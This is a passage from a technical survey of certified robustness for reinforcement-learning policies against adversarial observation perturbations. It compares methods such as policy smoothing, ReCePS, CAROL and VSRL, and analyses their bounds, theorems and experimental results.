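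In other respects, the attacker of Kumar and colleagues is stronger. It can use its whole budget on a single reading, which a per-step limit would prevent, and it can react to everything that has happened so far, whereas the adversary ν in the standard definition uses only the current state. Neither set of attackers contains the other, so a certificate against one does not imply a certificate against the other.

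CAROL also certifies the trained policy itself, whereas policy smoothing certifies that policy with noise added, which may perform much worse. The noise must also remain secret until the attacker has acted. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can predict the agent's random numbers or tamper with the observation after the agent adds the noise.

### CROP: actions as well as rewards

Around the same time, Wu and colleagues used noise in CROP to certify both single actions and total rewards. They applied it to policies that other researchers had trained for robustness, on two Atari games, a highway simulation and CartPole.

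To certify actions, CROP averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. The average changes only gradually as the observation moves, so a large gap between the best action and the runner-up guarantees that the choice stays the same within a certain radius. Calculating that radius requires the lowest and highest values the Q-network can output. CROP estimates them from sampled episodes, and Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) showed in *Breaking the Barrier* how much the radius depends on this estimate. Suppose the two best actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies. If the network's outputs range from −10 to 10, the certified radius is 0.007. If they range from −3.5 to 3.5, it is 0.086. Estimating too narrow a range can therefore make the certified radius twelve times too large.

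They address this by having each noisy copy vote for one action and averaging the votes. Each action's share of the vote always lies between 0 and 1, so the range doesn't need to be estimated.

CROP certifies total reward in two ways. Global smoothing samples noisy episodes, as Kumar and colleagues do. The other method searches through the action changes that an attacker could cause and follows their consequences, which gives tighter bounds. In the comparison in *ReCePS* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), CROP's global bound was much weaker than that of Kumar and colleagues. Mu and colleagues also point out that CROP does not cover attackers who adapt to earlier steps.

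### ReCePS: other norms

Mu and colleagues treat an attack on a noisy policy as a change in the probability distribution over episodes, from P to Q. An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P by averaging f(Q/P) over P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Their method, ReCePS, first works out the largest divergence D that the attacker's budget allows, then looks for the lowest expected reward among all distributions within D of P.

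There are infinitely many such distributions, but convex duality reduces the search to two numbers, ν > 0 and η. The certified reward is the maximum of

ν[η − E f*(η + D − J/ν)],

where J is the total reward of an episode without an attack, E is the average over such episodes, and f* is another convex function, derived from f. Any choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, and a good choice gives a high one. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose the two numbers and 10,000 new ones to estimate the average with 99% confidence. This division is useful for checking, because a checker can take ν and η as given and doesn't have to trust the program that found them.

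The choice of f determines which attackers the method can handle. One choice covers ℓ2 budgets, and another, the total variation distance, covers ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes. The total variation distance is 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. Mu and colleagues print a different expression, which can't be right because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no attack. Li and colleagues prove the correct formula in their 2026 work on risk-averse certificates.

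The table compares three bounds for a task that the agent completes 95% of the time without an attack, with σ = 0.2. CROP's global bound relies on a limit on how fast the expected reward can change, and the last column uses the same limit.

| Budget B | Neyman-Pearson bound | ReCePS with total variation | CROP's global bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 85.1% | 75.1% |
| 0.1 | 87.4% | 75.3% | 55.1% |
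| 0.2 | 74.0% | 56.7% | 15.2% |
| 0.4 | 36.1% | 26.7% | 0% |

An attacker who stays within an ℓ1 budget of B also stays within an ℓ2 budget of B, so the Neyman-Pearson column also applies to ℓ1 attackers. The separate ℓ1 certificate therefore adds nothing for tasks that end in success or failure.

For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues report higher certified rewards than Kumar and colleagues on Cartpole and especially on Freeway. This is surprising because the older bound is already the best possible when the exact distribution of rewards without an attack is known. In a one-step game where the reward falls steadily as the noisy reading rises, the attacker reaches the bound at every threshold at once. If both certificates are valid, the improvement must come from how they handle a finite sample. That is plausible, given how much the margin at each threshold can lower the certified reward. Mu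 and colleagues also found that the two bounds moved closer together as σ grew.

ReCePS can also certify against attacks that change up to a set number of actions in an episode. To prepare for these attacks, the agent chooses a bad action at random with a fixed probability, both in training and in use. In Cartpole, a higher probability made the policy more robust.

### Training for a better certificate

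The bound depends on how well the policy performs under noise, so better training can raise it. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) goes further by penalising a Q-network when its best action scores only slightly higher than the runner-up, since a small disturbance could then reverse the order. Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning inflated the Q-values and made training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network in the ordinary way, and the first network learns to imitate the second's choices while widening the gap between its own top two scores.

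The certificate still uses Kumar and colleagues' method and is computed from 10,000 episodes of the finished policy, so it would hold even if the theory behind the training method were wrong.

The largest improvement was on a version of Cartpole in which the agent sees the last five observations. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1. On a highway simulation, with σ between 0.4 and 2, it also did clearly better than training with noise alone. The gains on Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist were smaller. Training took about twice as long on most tasks, for example 30 hours instead of 15 on Freeway. The method works only for discrete actions.

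Wang and colleagues also recorded the smallest gap between the top two actions over 10,000 games of Cartpole. The gap was zero for policies trained with noise alone and typically below 0.0001 for CAMP. So even a CAMP policy has almost no per-decision guarantee at its closest decision. Its total reward can still have a useful guarantee, because that bound doesn't depend on any single action.

### Certifying against bad episodes

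The risk-averse certificate of Li and colleagues, from September 2026, extends ReCePS from the average reward to the quantity (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the total reward and β is a negative number. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose one policy always earns 10, while another earns 12 in nine episodes out of ten and 2 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 11, but with β = −0.4 it scores only 7.4, while the first scores 10.

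They tested the certificate on Lunar Lander with σ = 0.05, on CartPole with σ = 0.2, and on a problem in which an agent decides when to repair a deteriorating machine, with σ = 0.5. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified rewards, even when the certificate was for the plain average reward. In the repair problem, this is because a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to delay a badly needed repair. On Lunar Lander, however, too much caution lowered the certified reward, which rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then fell at −0.8.

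Li and colleagues state their result for every ℓp norm with finite p, but they assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. This assumption is safe for ℓ2, because Kumar and colleagues proved that changing only the first observation is the worst case. The ℓ2 result also covers ℓ1 attackers. For p above 2, the assumption leaves out stronger attacks, because an attacker can spread the perturbation over many steps to increase its ℓ2 norm within the same ℓp budget. Li and colleagues' experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

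### What the noise costs

The bound weakens quickly once B exceeds σ, so a certificate against larger attacks requires more noise. But more noise also lowers p. Sun and colleagues measured how noise affects performance on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, using a scale on which an ordinary DQN scores 1. Adding noise after training reduced the DQN's score to 0.42. Robustly trained policies did no better. RADIAL fell from 0.93 to 0.31 and SA-DQN from 0.95 to 0.35. None of these policies was trained with noise, so the figures overstate the loss for policies that were, like those of Kumar and colleagues.

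Sun and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training a second network to remove the noise from each observation before it reaches the policy. The DQN scored 0.99 with this denoiser. For continuous actions, they trained PPO policies with noise from the start, and when not under attack, most of these got more reward than their unsmoothed counterparts.

Sun and colleagues also found that earlier tests had made smoothed policies look too robust. Kumar and colleagues' smoothed policies had done much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but they could not tell whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak. Sun and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for the noise. On Freeway, one of their own smoothed policies scored 34 without an attack, 32 under a standard attack, and 6.6 under the new one. On RoadRunner, the standard attack reduced the score from 47,480 to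 17,740, and the new one reduced it to zero. These attacks could change every pixel in every frame, which is far beyond what the certificates cover.

The certified budgets for image-based tasks are small. An Atari frame in these experiments has 84 × 84 pixels, so changing every pixel by one of its 255 grey levels uses an ℓ2 budget of 84. The higher noise level in the CAMP experiments was 25.5 grey levels. At that level, a policy with a 99% success rate is guaranteed only a 17% success rate against an attacker who makes this barely visible change to a single frame.

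On the flat road, the noise can move the car further off course than the attack can. Without an attack, the smoothed car strays more than 56 centimetres from the centre line in one episode out of twenty, while an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the original car by at most ten centimetres. Policy smoothing cannot reproduce that stronger guarantee because it does not use the equation s′ = s + a.

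## CAROL: a reward certificate computed on a learned environment model

A verifier that knows how actions change the state can follow an attack from one step to the next. Usually, though, no equation for the environment is available, and the agent only sees what happens when it acts. CAROL, a method by Yang and colleagues, therefore trains a neural network on the agent's experience to model the environment, predicting the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Because a verifier can read this model's weights, it can pass sets of states through the policy and the model in turn and compute the lowest total reward an attacker could cause.

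CAROL produces an episode-level certificate for policies with continuous states and actions. The attacker may shift every coordinate of every observation by up to ε. The certificate is computed on the learned model, so it applies to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate.

### The abstract trace

Yang and colleagues illustrate the computation with a two-step problem in which the transition function is known. The state s starts at 1, and the policy sets its action a equal to the state it observes. The next state is s + a plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward at each step is s + a. The noise averages out, so without an attack the agent's expected rewards are 2 and then 4, for a total of 6.

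Now let the attacker shift each observation by up to 0.5. The verifier replaces each number with an interval (the noise is left out here):

| Step | True state | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.5] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [2.5, 5.5] |

The rewards add up to [4, 8], so no allowed attacker can push the expected total below 4. With more state variables, each interval becomes a box with one interval per coordinate. The sequence of boxes, called the abstract trace, contains every trajectory the attacker can cause, and CAROL returns it as the certificate.

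The bound of 4 is exact, because an attacker who always makes the observation 0.5 too low brings the total to 4. This is partly luck, since intervals lose no precision with the policy a = s. They are looser with a = −s, as they were for the car on the flat road. Here they would give a lower bound of −2, when the true worst case is −1. Robots stay upright by making corrections, so they are more like the a = −s case.

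Now suppose the transition function comes from a learned model whose predicted next state can be wrong by up to 0.1. The verifier widens each predicted state by that amount. The second state then lies in [1.4, 2.6], the second reward in [2.3, 5.7], and the lower bound on the total falls from 4 to 3.8. CAROL also widens the predicted rewards, since they come from the same network. If the rewards can also be wrong by up to 0.1, the lower bound falls further, to 3.6.

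The drop is small only because there are two steps. In this problem, the state and any error in it double at every step. Over ten steps, a next-state error of 0.1 lowers the bound from 1,028 to 825.

To handle randomness, the verifier draws a starting state and the noise, computes the worst case with both held fixed, and averages the results over many draws. Because the verifier computes the worst case separately for each draw, the certificate covers even an attacker who can foresee the environment's noise.

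### The training loop

CAROL builds on MBPO, an existing algorithm that trains a policy mostly on artificial experience generated by a learned model. One round of CAROL works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the transitions the agent has seen in the real environment.
2. Let the policy act in the model to generate artificial experience, and in the real environment to collect more data.
3. Pick a state from the artificial experience. Run the policy in the model from there without an attacker to get the nominal reward R_o, then push boxes through the same steps to get the worst-case reward R_min.
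4. Adjust the policy's weights to reduce L + λ(R_o − R_min − Δ), where L is MBPO's ordinary loss and Δ is the largest acceptable gap.
5. Raise λ if the gap exceeds Δ, and lower it, though never below zero, if the gap is smaller.

The last three steps repeat many times within a round. λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalized. If the policy keeps losing too much reward under attack, λ rises until robustness outweighs the ordinary loss. The verifier uses interval bounds here because they take little compute and are differentiable, so gradient descent can tighten them. The attack radius starts near zero and grows during training. Yang and colleagues estimate that this procedure makes each training step about twice as slow as in MBPO.

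Constraining the gap can rule out a policy that is better both with and without an attacker. In the two-step problem, the gap is 2. Suppose Δ is 1 and the policy has the form a = k × observation, so training can change only k. To satisfy the constraint, training has to lower k from 1 to about 0.56. This shrinks the gap to 1, but it also lowers the reward without an attack from 6 to 4 and the worst-case reward from 4 to 3. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues report the worst-case reward itself, which avoids this problem.

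CAROL's experiments also all use a training horizon of one step. Training therefore penalises the policy for reward an attacker can take away immediately, but not for damage that builds up later. The multi-step certificate comes from running the verifier over more steps after training. The choice is understandable, because a longer training horizon would take more computation and give looser interval bounds. But it makes CAROL's training closer to that of SA-PPO and RADIAL, which also consider one step at a time, than a reader might expect from the phrase "episode-level". CAROL differs from them in measuring harm by the reward a model predicts.

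The theorem in the final version of the paper shows that, if a provably robust policy exists, an exact solution of CAROL's optimisation problem is provably robust and has an ordinary loss no higher than that of any other provably robust policy. Gradient descent on a neural network may not find an exact solution, but in practice this matters little for the guarantee, because the verifier checks the finished policy regardless of how it was trained. *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, the January 2023 version of the paper by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, made the stronger claim that the training loop converges to a certifiable policy.

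### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem connects the verifier's result to the real environment. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂# − √(Var[R#] / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) · C.

R is the policy's expected reward in the real environment under the strongest allowed attacker. R̂# is the average lower bound over N sampled traces, each T steps long.

The square root term accounts for sampling error. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is rather loose. With 25 traces and 95% confidence, the term subtracts 0.89 standard deviations of the traces' lower bounds. Reducing that to 0.1 standard deviations would take 2,000 traces.

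The last term accounts for the model's error. The verifier widens its boxes by an error margin ε_E, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error at a given step exceeds this margin. The true state therefore stays inside the boxes for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ_E)^T. The experiments use δ_E = 0.1, so the probability of leaving the boxes could be as high as 0.65 over ten steps and 0.88 over twenty. Keeping this upper bound at 0.1 over a full episode of 1,000 steps would require a δ_E of about 0.0001.

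C limits how far the certified reward can be from the truth once the state has left the boxes:

C = L_r(1 + L_π) · d_E · [x^T + (1 − x)T − 1] / (1 − x)², with x = L_E L_π.

Here d_E is the model's largest error at any state and action. L_r, L_π and L_E are Lipschitz constants for the reward, the policy and the model, which limit how fast each function's output can change as its input changes. The number x describes how much an error in the state grows from one step to the next. C grows roughly in proportion to the horizon if x is below 1, and exponentially if x is above 1.

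The printed value of x is too small, however. An error in the state affects the model's next prediction both directly and through the policy's action, but the proof includes only the effect through the action. For example, a policy that ignores its observations has L_π = 0, so the formula implies that errors never carry over to the next step. But a car that nobody steers keeps its offset, and new errors add to it. Replacing L_E L_π with L_E(1 + L_π) repairs the argument. In the two-step problem, this changes x from 1 to 2, which matches the doubling of the state. Over ten steps, the same change raises the fraction in the formula for C from 45 to 1,013.

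Suppose that, for that problem, the next-state error is at most 0.1 with probability 0.9 and never more than 0.2. The verifier samples 25 traces, whose lower bounds on reward average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 2. The sampling term is then 1.79, and the model term is 0.19 × 0.4, or 0.08. Subtracting both from 3.8 gives a guaranteed reward of about 1.9. Most of the loss comes from the small sample and is easy to reduce by sampling more traces. Over ten steps, the model term alone is about 264 with the corrected x, compared with a bound of 825 before deductions, and more traces would not reduce it.

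The certified rewards in Yang and colleagues' charts are values of R̂# before either deduction. They account for the margin ε_E but not for the possibility that the error exceeds it. The theorem therefore guarantees a lower reward than the charts show, by an amount that depends on Lipschitz constants that can be very large for neural networks.

The theorem also has a version for discrete states and actions in a deterministic environment, where the model's prediction is either right or wrong. This version replaces C with T(r_max − r_min), the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards. With δ_E = 0.1, it subtracts 65% of this range at ten steps and 88% at twenty. If a policy's R̂# is less than 65% of the way up the range, its ten-step guarantee is vacuous because it falls below the lowest possible total reward.

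### Measuring the model's error

The theorem depends on a bound on the model's error at every state and action, including those that only an attacker would cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this is very hard. They estimate it on states and actions from a set of random policies, and set ε_E to cover 90% of the error distribution. The January 2023 version skipped this step and set ε_E to zero in all its certified results, so those certificates applied only to the learned model.

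The car example shows how an estimate like this can go wrong. Suppose the road is cambered, so that s′ = 2s + a, but the model has learned the flat-road equation s′ = s + a. The model's error then equals the car's distance from the centre line. If all the test data come from within 0.1 metres of the line, the measured error never exceeds 0.1. A verifier that computes perfect bounds and allows for a model error of 0.1 would find that sensor errors of up to 0.1 metres cannot put the car more than 0.2 metres off centre, and would certify a ten-step loss of at most 2. The attacker can actually cause a loss of 5.5 by pushing the car outside the tested range, where the model's error is greater than 0.1.

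Once training is over, the model's error at any given state is fixed, so a δ_E of 10% can only describe the share of some collection of states where the error exceeds ε_E. The proof multiplies by 1 − δ_E once per step, as though each new state independently had a 10% chance of being one of them. But the attacker influences which states come up, and one who finds the high-error states could steer the agent into them far more often.

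The appendix to the final version instead assumes that the *largest* error over all the steps of a run stays below ε_E with probability 1 − δ_E. Under that assumption, the chance of leaving the boxes would be 0.1 at any horizon, and the theorem's guarantee would be weaker than necessary. But the error would then have to stay below ε_E throughout 90% of runs under attack, which is a much stronger requirement than staying below it in 90% of individual predictions.

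The theorem also assumes that the noise in the environment does not depend on the state or the action. This assumption fails for a robot that slips more on wet ground than on dry. Yang and colleagues list it among CAROL's limitations and hope that verifiers designed for probabilistic systems will remove the need for it. Even when the assumption holds, a very random environment increases Var[R#] and weakens the bound.

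### Four simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Ant and three other simulated robots that learn to move forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a running robot called HalfCheetah. Episodes last 1,000 steps. During training, the attack radius rose to 0.05 for Walker2d and Ant and 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The certificates use a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 13 to 19 times smaller, because approximation errors build up when the verifier passes boxes through the networks repeatedly. For the final certificates, the verifier used CROWN's tighter bounds and averaged over 25 starting states.

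CAROL's policies had higher certified rewards than plain MBPO's, but the results worsened as the horizon grew. CAROL could no longer give a good certified reward for Ant at ten steps (1% of an episode) or for HalfCheetah at twenty (2%). The traces also start at the beginning of an episode, so they don't cover attacks on a robot that is already running at full speed.

Loose bounds seem to contribute more to the short horizons than model error does. The January 2023 version assumed a perfect model and reported trouble at the same horizons on the same two robots. In the final version, Yang and colleagues repeated the certification with ε_E set to zero. The certified rewards rose, and Walker2d got reasonable certificates over longer horizons, but the pattern hardly changed. A test with a known attack also suggests that the bounds are loose. At a radius of 0.05, the attack lowered the Ant policy's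 reward over whole episodes by only 6%, while the verifier had trouble certifying ten steps at a radius of 0.004. A stronger attack might do more damage.

Yang and colleagues also compared CAROL with SA-PPO and RADIAL, whose policies come without an environment model. To make the comparison fair, they trained five separate models on data from five other policies and used these models to certify every policy. CAROL's certified rewards were slightly lower than with its own model but consistently higher than those of the other methods.

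The check with separate models was also useful because, in CAROL's training loop, the policy could learn to favour states where its own model has tight bounds or overly optimistic predictions. The result suggests that this effect was not large. It is less clear how varied the separate models were. Yang and colleagues call the five policies random in the final version, but in January 2023 they described them as ordinarily trained, three with MBPO and two with a related algorithm.

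The rewards over full episodes were measured in tests and are not certified. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which is designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. The attacks use the larger training radii.

| Robot and attack radius | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
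| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

CAROL did much better than MBPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, where MBPO was fragile. It performed about as well as the other robust methods on Hopper and Ant, better on HalfCheetah and worse on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah result is uncertain because CAROL's reward there had a standard deviation of 2,402 without an attack, and the policy lost about a third of its reward under attack while SA-PPO lost none.

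All of these figures come from a single attack that is far from the strongest available. CAROL's policies might do much worse against a learned adversary, as the ordinary Ant policy discussed earlier did, and CAROL's certificates could not rule this out at these radii.

To see how tight the certificates are, Yang and colleagues plotted the certified bound and the reward under the MAD attack from the same starting state. The bound was always below the reward, as a sound bound should be, and the gap widened with the horizon. They suggest two explanations for the gap, a weak attack and approximation and model errors accumulating in the bound, but the plots can't distinguish between them.

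Learning from artificial experience shortened CAROL's training. A variant that took the data for its ordinary loss from the real environment converged much more slowly and reached similar or lower rewards. On Ant, the variant's training schedule ran for five million steps, compared with 900,000 for CAROL.

A better verifier might extend the horizon. CAROL doesn't depend on a particular kind of bound, so it could use shapes that fit the reachable states more closely than boxes. Yang and colleagues mention zonotopes, which can represent relationships between variables, and general polyhedra. Both require more computation, and they may not be differentiable, which would rule out training with them by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues also suggest extending CAROL to disturbances of the environment itself, which its certificates do not cover.

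### What another program can check

Yang and colleagues call CAROL's certificate "machine-checkable", and in one sense it is. Another program can recompute the abstract trace from the policy, the model, the starting states, the noise draws and the margins ε and ε_E. It can confirm that each box contains everything reachable from the previous box, then add up the lower limits of the rewards. CAROL's public code includes an example Hopper policy and its models, so anyone can try this.

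Recomputing the trace takes about as much work as producing it. If the second program uses the same verification software, it will repeat any mistakes in that software. Yang and colleagues describe CROWN as a third-party verifier, meaning that other researchers wrote it. No separate proof checker confirms its results, so the user has to trust CROWN's code and its rounding of decimal numbers.

The trace also provides no evidence about the real environment, so it can't show that ε_E is large enough. Checking that requires new data from the environment, and the check covers only the states in that data. Checking a policy-smoothing certificate also requires new episodes, but those test the certified quantity itself. With CAROL, new data can test individual predictions of the model, and drawing a conclusion about total reward from them relies on the theorem and its assumptions.

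### Work since 2023

Most recent work on episode-level certificates uses noise-based methods. Li and colleagues reviewed certification methods in September 2026, covering CARRL, CROP, policy smoothing and ReCePS but not CAROL. More than three years earlier, CAROL had improved a policy's certificates instead of only computing them. Li and colleagues describe their own risk-averse training as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to do this.

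*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with CAROL, applies part of CAROL's method to computer networks. It trains a congestion controller, which decides how much data a computer may have in transit at once. Too much data causes queues to build up, and too little leaves the link idle. C3 adjusts a learned controller called Orca, which multiplies or divides the limit proposed by a standard hand-written algorithm by up to four.

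C3 keeps the verifier in the training loop, which the dissertation *Learning-Directed Systems with Safety and Robustness Certificates* calls "verification in the learning loop". But it has no learned environment model and certifies single decisions. One property requires that the controller not raise the limit when recent queueing delays have been long, or lower it when they have been short. Another requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the limit by at most 1%.

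At each training step, the verifier computes an interval for the controller's output, and the controller earns a bonus equal to the share of that interval that satisfies the property. Training can increase this bonus even when the proof fails, whereas a pass-or-fail bonus would rarely reward the controller early on. CAROL's gap between nominal and worst-case reward has the same advantage.

Yang and colleagues tested C3 on emulated links that followed 22 patterns of changing bandwidth, four of them recorded on real networks. The verifier fully certified the robustness property at 44% to 70% of time steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca. For the property about queueing delays, the figure was 50% to 71%. On links with large buffers, the version of C3 trained for this second property had a 95th-percentile queueing delay 29% to 78% lower than Orca's. These results are better than CAROL's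 in that they hold at many points throughout a run, but they don't guarantee anything about the run as a whole. Yang and colleagues argue only that robustness at each step makes small errors less likely to accumulate. The project has since been renamed *Canopy*.

*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) aims to measure model error better by applying conformal prediction to whole runs instead of single predictions. The method records calibration runs that the model was not trained on and gives each one a score for how badly the model fits it. If a new run is of the same kind as these, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all the scores. With 99 calibration runs, the new score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. The paper uses this limit to bound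 a robot's average tracking error over the run.

For CAROL, an approach like this would avoid two of the theorem's problems. It would not need a limit on the error at every state and action, and the 90% would cover the entire run instead of shrinking with each step. But it requires the new run to be of the same kind as the calibration runs. An attacker tries to drive the agent into states it would not normally visit, so error estimates based on calibration runs without an attacker could be far too low. Recording the runs under known attacks would help, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks that behave like those.

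## Verified safe control over many steps in neural network dynamics

CAROL's certificates became weak after ten to twenty steps. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, proved controllers safe for up to 80 steps by working on an easier problem. Their method, VSRL, certifies safety instead of reward, leaves out the attacker, and assumes that the environment is a small neural network whose weights the verifier can read. (Junlin Wu, the first author, is a different Wu from CROP's.)

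The designer chooses a box of starting states and a set of unsafe states. VSRL must prove that, from every starting state in the box, the controller avoids every unsafe state for the first K steps. In the lane-following task, for example, the car starts up to 0.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A state is unsafe if the car is more than 0.7 metres from the centre, points more than 45 degrees away from the lane's direction or is driving too fast.

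Since the controller and the dynamics are both ReLU networks, chaining K copies of each produces one deep network that maps a starting state to the state K steps later. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes a box that contains every possible output of this network. If the box doesn't touch an unsafe region, the system is safe at step K. The bounds loosen as the horizon grows, a common problem that VSRL addresses in three ways.

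### Lengthening the horizon during training

VSRL starts with a controller from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method and divides the box of starting states into a grid of cells, because smaller cells give tighter bounds. It mostly splits the variables that matter for safety, such as a drone's position and angle. Training then has K phases, and phase k works as follows:

1. For each cell, compute a box containing all the states the system could be in after k steps.
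2. Collect the cells whose boxes overlap an unsafe region.
3. Train the controller to remove these overlaps while still earning reward, until none remain or the attempts run out.
4. Store the cells whose boxes came close to an unsafe region, and keep training on them in later phases.

This is a form of curriculum learning, in which the task becomes harder as training goes on. The controller must be safe at every step up to K, and without the stored near-failures, a change that fixes step 30 could make step 12 unsafe again.

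If an obstacle occupies the interval [a, b] and the verifier places the drone in [l, u], the training penalty is max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0), which is positive only when the intervals overlap. For example, if the obstacle lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the drone between 0.1 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and it falls to zero once u drops to 0.4. Training can reduce the penalty by steering the drone away from the obstacle or by tightening the verifier's bound. Like CAROL, VSRL therefore favors controllers that are easy to verify as well as safe.

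### Verifying in segments

Computing gradients through dozens of chained steps needs more memory than a typical graphics card has. VSRL divides the horizon into segments and uses the box at the end of one segment as the starting box for the next, so the verifier handles only one segment at a time. For a 20-step horizon in lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell from 186 seconds to 25. For an eight-step horizon with a 3D quadrotor drone, the time fell from 404 seconds to 50.

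This saving can loosen the bounds, because each new starting box ignores how the variables are related. If a drone is only near an obstacle when flying away from it, the next segment must still allow for a drone that is near the obstacle and flying towards it. Wu and colleagues argue that the boxes between segments tend to be tight anyway, because training has already tightened them.

### Several controllers

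A single controller may be hard to verify for every starting state. VSRL keeps the trained controller for the cells where the proof succeeds, groups the remaining cells by the kind of safety violation, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every cell has a verified controller. When a run begins, the system looks up the starting state and uses the matching controller for the whole run.

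Lane following needed only one controller. For the 3D quadrotor, one controller could be verified for 74.7% of the starting region, and additional controllers covered the rest.

The procedure is partly manual. According to the project's code page, users should stop training if the reward drops significantly, then split the starting region and continue from a checkpoint of their choice. Users therefore decide how much reward to give up for a proof that covers more steps.

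### Eighty steps, and what they cost

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with existing safe reinforcement learning methods on five tasks with 500-step episodes. The table shows how many steps the verifier could certify from the whole starting region and the average reward over full episodes. The best baseline may be a different method in each column.

| Task | Verified steps, VSRL | Verified steps, best baseline | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best baseline |
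|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The lane-following result is less impressive than it looks, because a method's count of verified steps stops as soon as the proof fails for any cell, however small. RESPO, the baseline with the highest reward, could be verified for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region. VSRL also covers the remaining 0.2%, but its reward is 44% lower. The reward depends on how close the car is to the lane's centre, the right heading and its target speed, so VSRL's car must do worse on at least one of these.

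The improvement is more convincing for the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles, where the best baseline could be verified for 50 steps from only 60.4% of the starting region and VSRL's reward was almost as high as any baseline's. But the quadrotors take a step every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and the 3D quadrotor's 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The drone could be about to hit something when that time ends. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than forward invariance, which keeps a system safe indefinitely and is the aim of the certificate functions in the next section.

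In tests over full episodes from ten million sampled starting states per task, VSRL's controllers never became unsafe, while the safest baseline on the 3D quadrotor failed from almost 12% of the starting states. This is strong evidence that the controllers stay safe well beyond the verified horizon, at least in the system used for the test.

Wu and colleagues don't say whether that system was the neural network or the original equations. They write that the dynamics of the environments "are approximated using NN", which suggests it was the network. If so, the ten million runs cannot reveal any error in the network's approximation, because the test and the proof both use the network.

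### A safe controller without an attacker

VSRL's proof covers every starting state in the box, but it assumes that the controller always sees the true state. In the example of the car on the cambered road, the next state without sensor errors is s′ = 2s − s = s, so the car stays where it starts. A car that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre therefore stays within a limit of 0.7 metres for any number of steps. But if an attacker can shift each reading by 0.1 metres, a car that starts at 0.5 metres can move to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.8 metres, which breaks the limit at the third step.

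Using several controllers adds another weakness. Each is verified only for its own part of the starting region, so a false first reading could select a controller not verified for the true starting state.

One could model an attacker by adding a sensor error at each step as an extra input to the chained network. The verifier would then cover every sequence of errors, but the added uncertainty would loosen the bounds and probably shorten the horizon over which it can verify safety.

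### Certified safety under perturbed observations

Two years earlier, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, had certified safety against an observation adversary with a different method. Their policies drive a car using images. Safety is hard to define in pixels, so they split the policy into two networks. One estimates the positions of other vehicles from the image, and the other uses these estimates to choose an action from a short list. A simulator provides the true positions, so they can train the first network by supervised learning and the second by reinforcement learning. They call this partially supervised reinforcement learning.

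Their algorithm, TASC, looks for the largest ε at which an attacker who alters every image by up to ε still cannot cause an unsafe state. From a known starting state, it repeats three operations:

1. Bound the first network's output to get a box containing every position estimate the attacker could cause.
2. Bound the second network's action values over that box to find every action the policy might choose.
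3. Simulate each of these actions and continue from the resulting states.

If no branch reaches an unsafe state within the horizon, TASC has certified ε. It then tries a larger ε and explores only the branches that the increase adds. TASC uses the same exhaustive search that Oikarinen and colleagues found too computationally demanding for whole episodes, but applies it to safety over 5, 10 or 15 steps.

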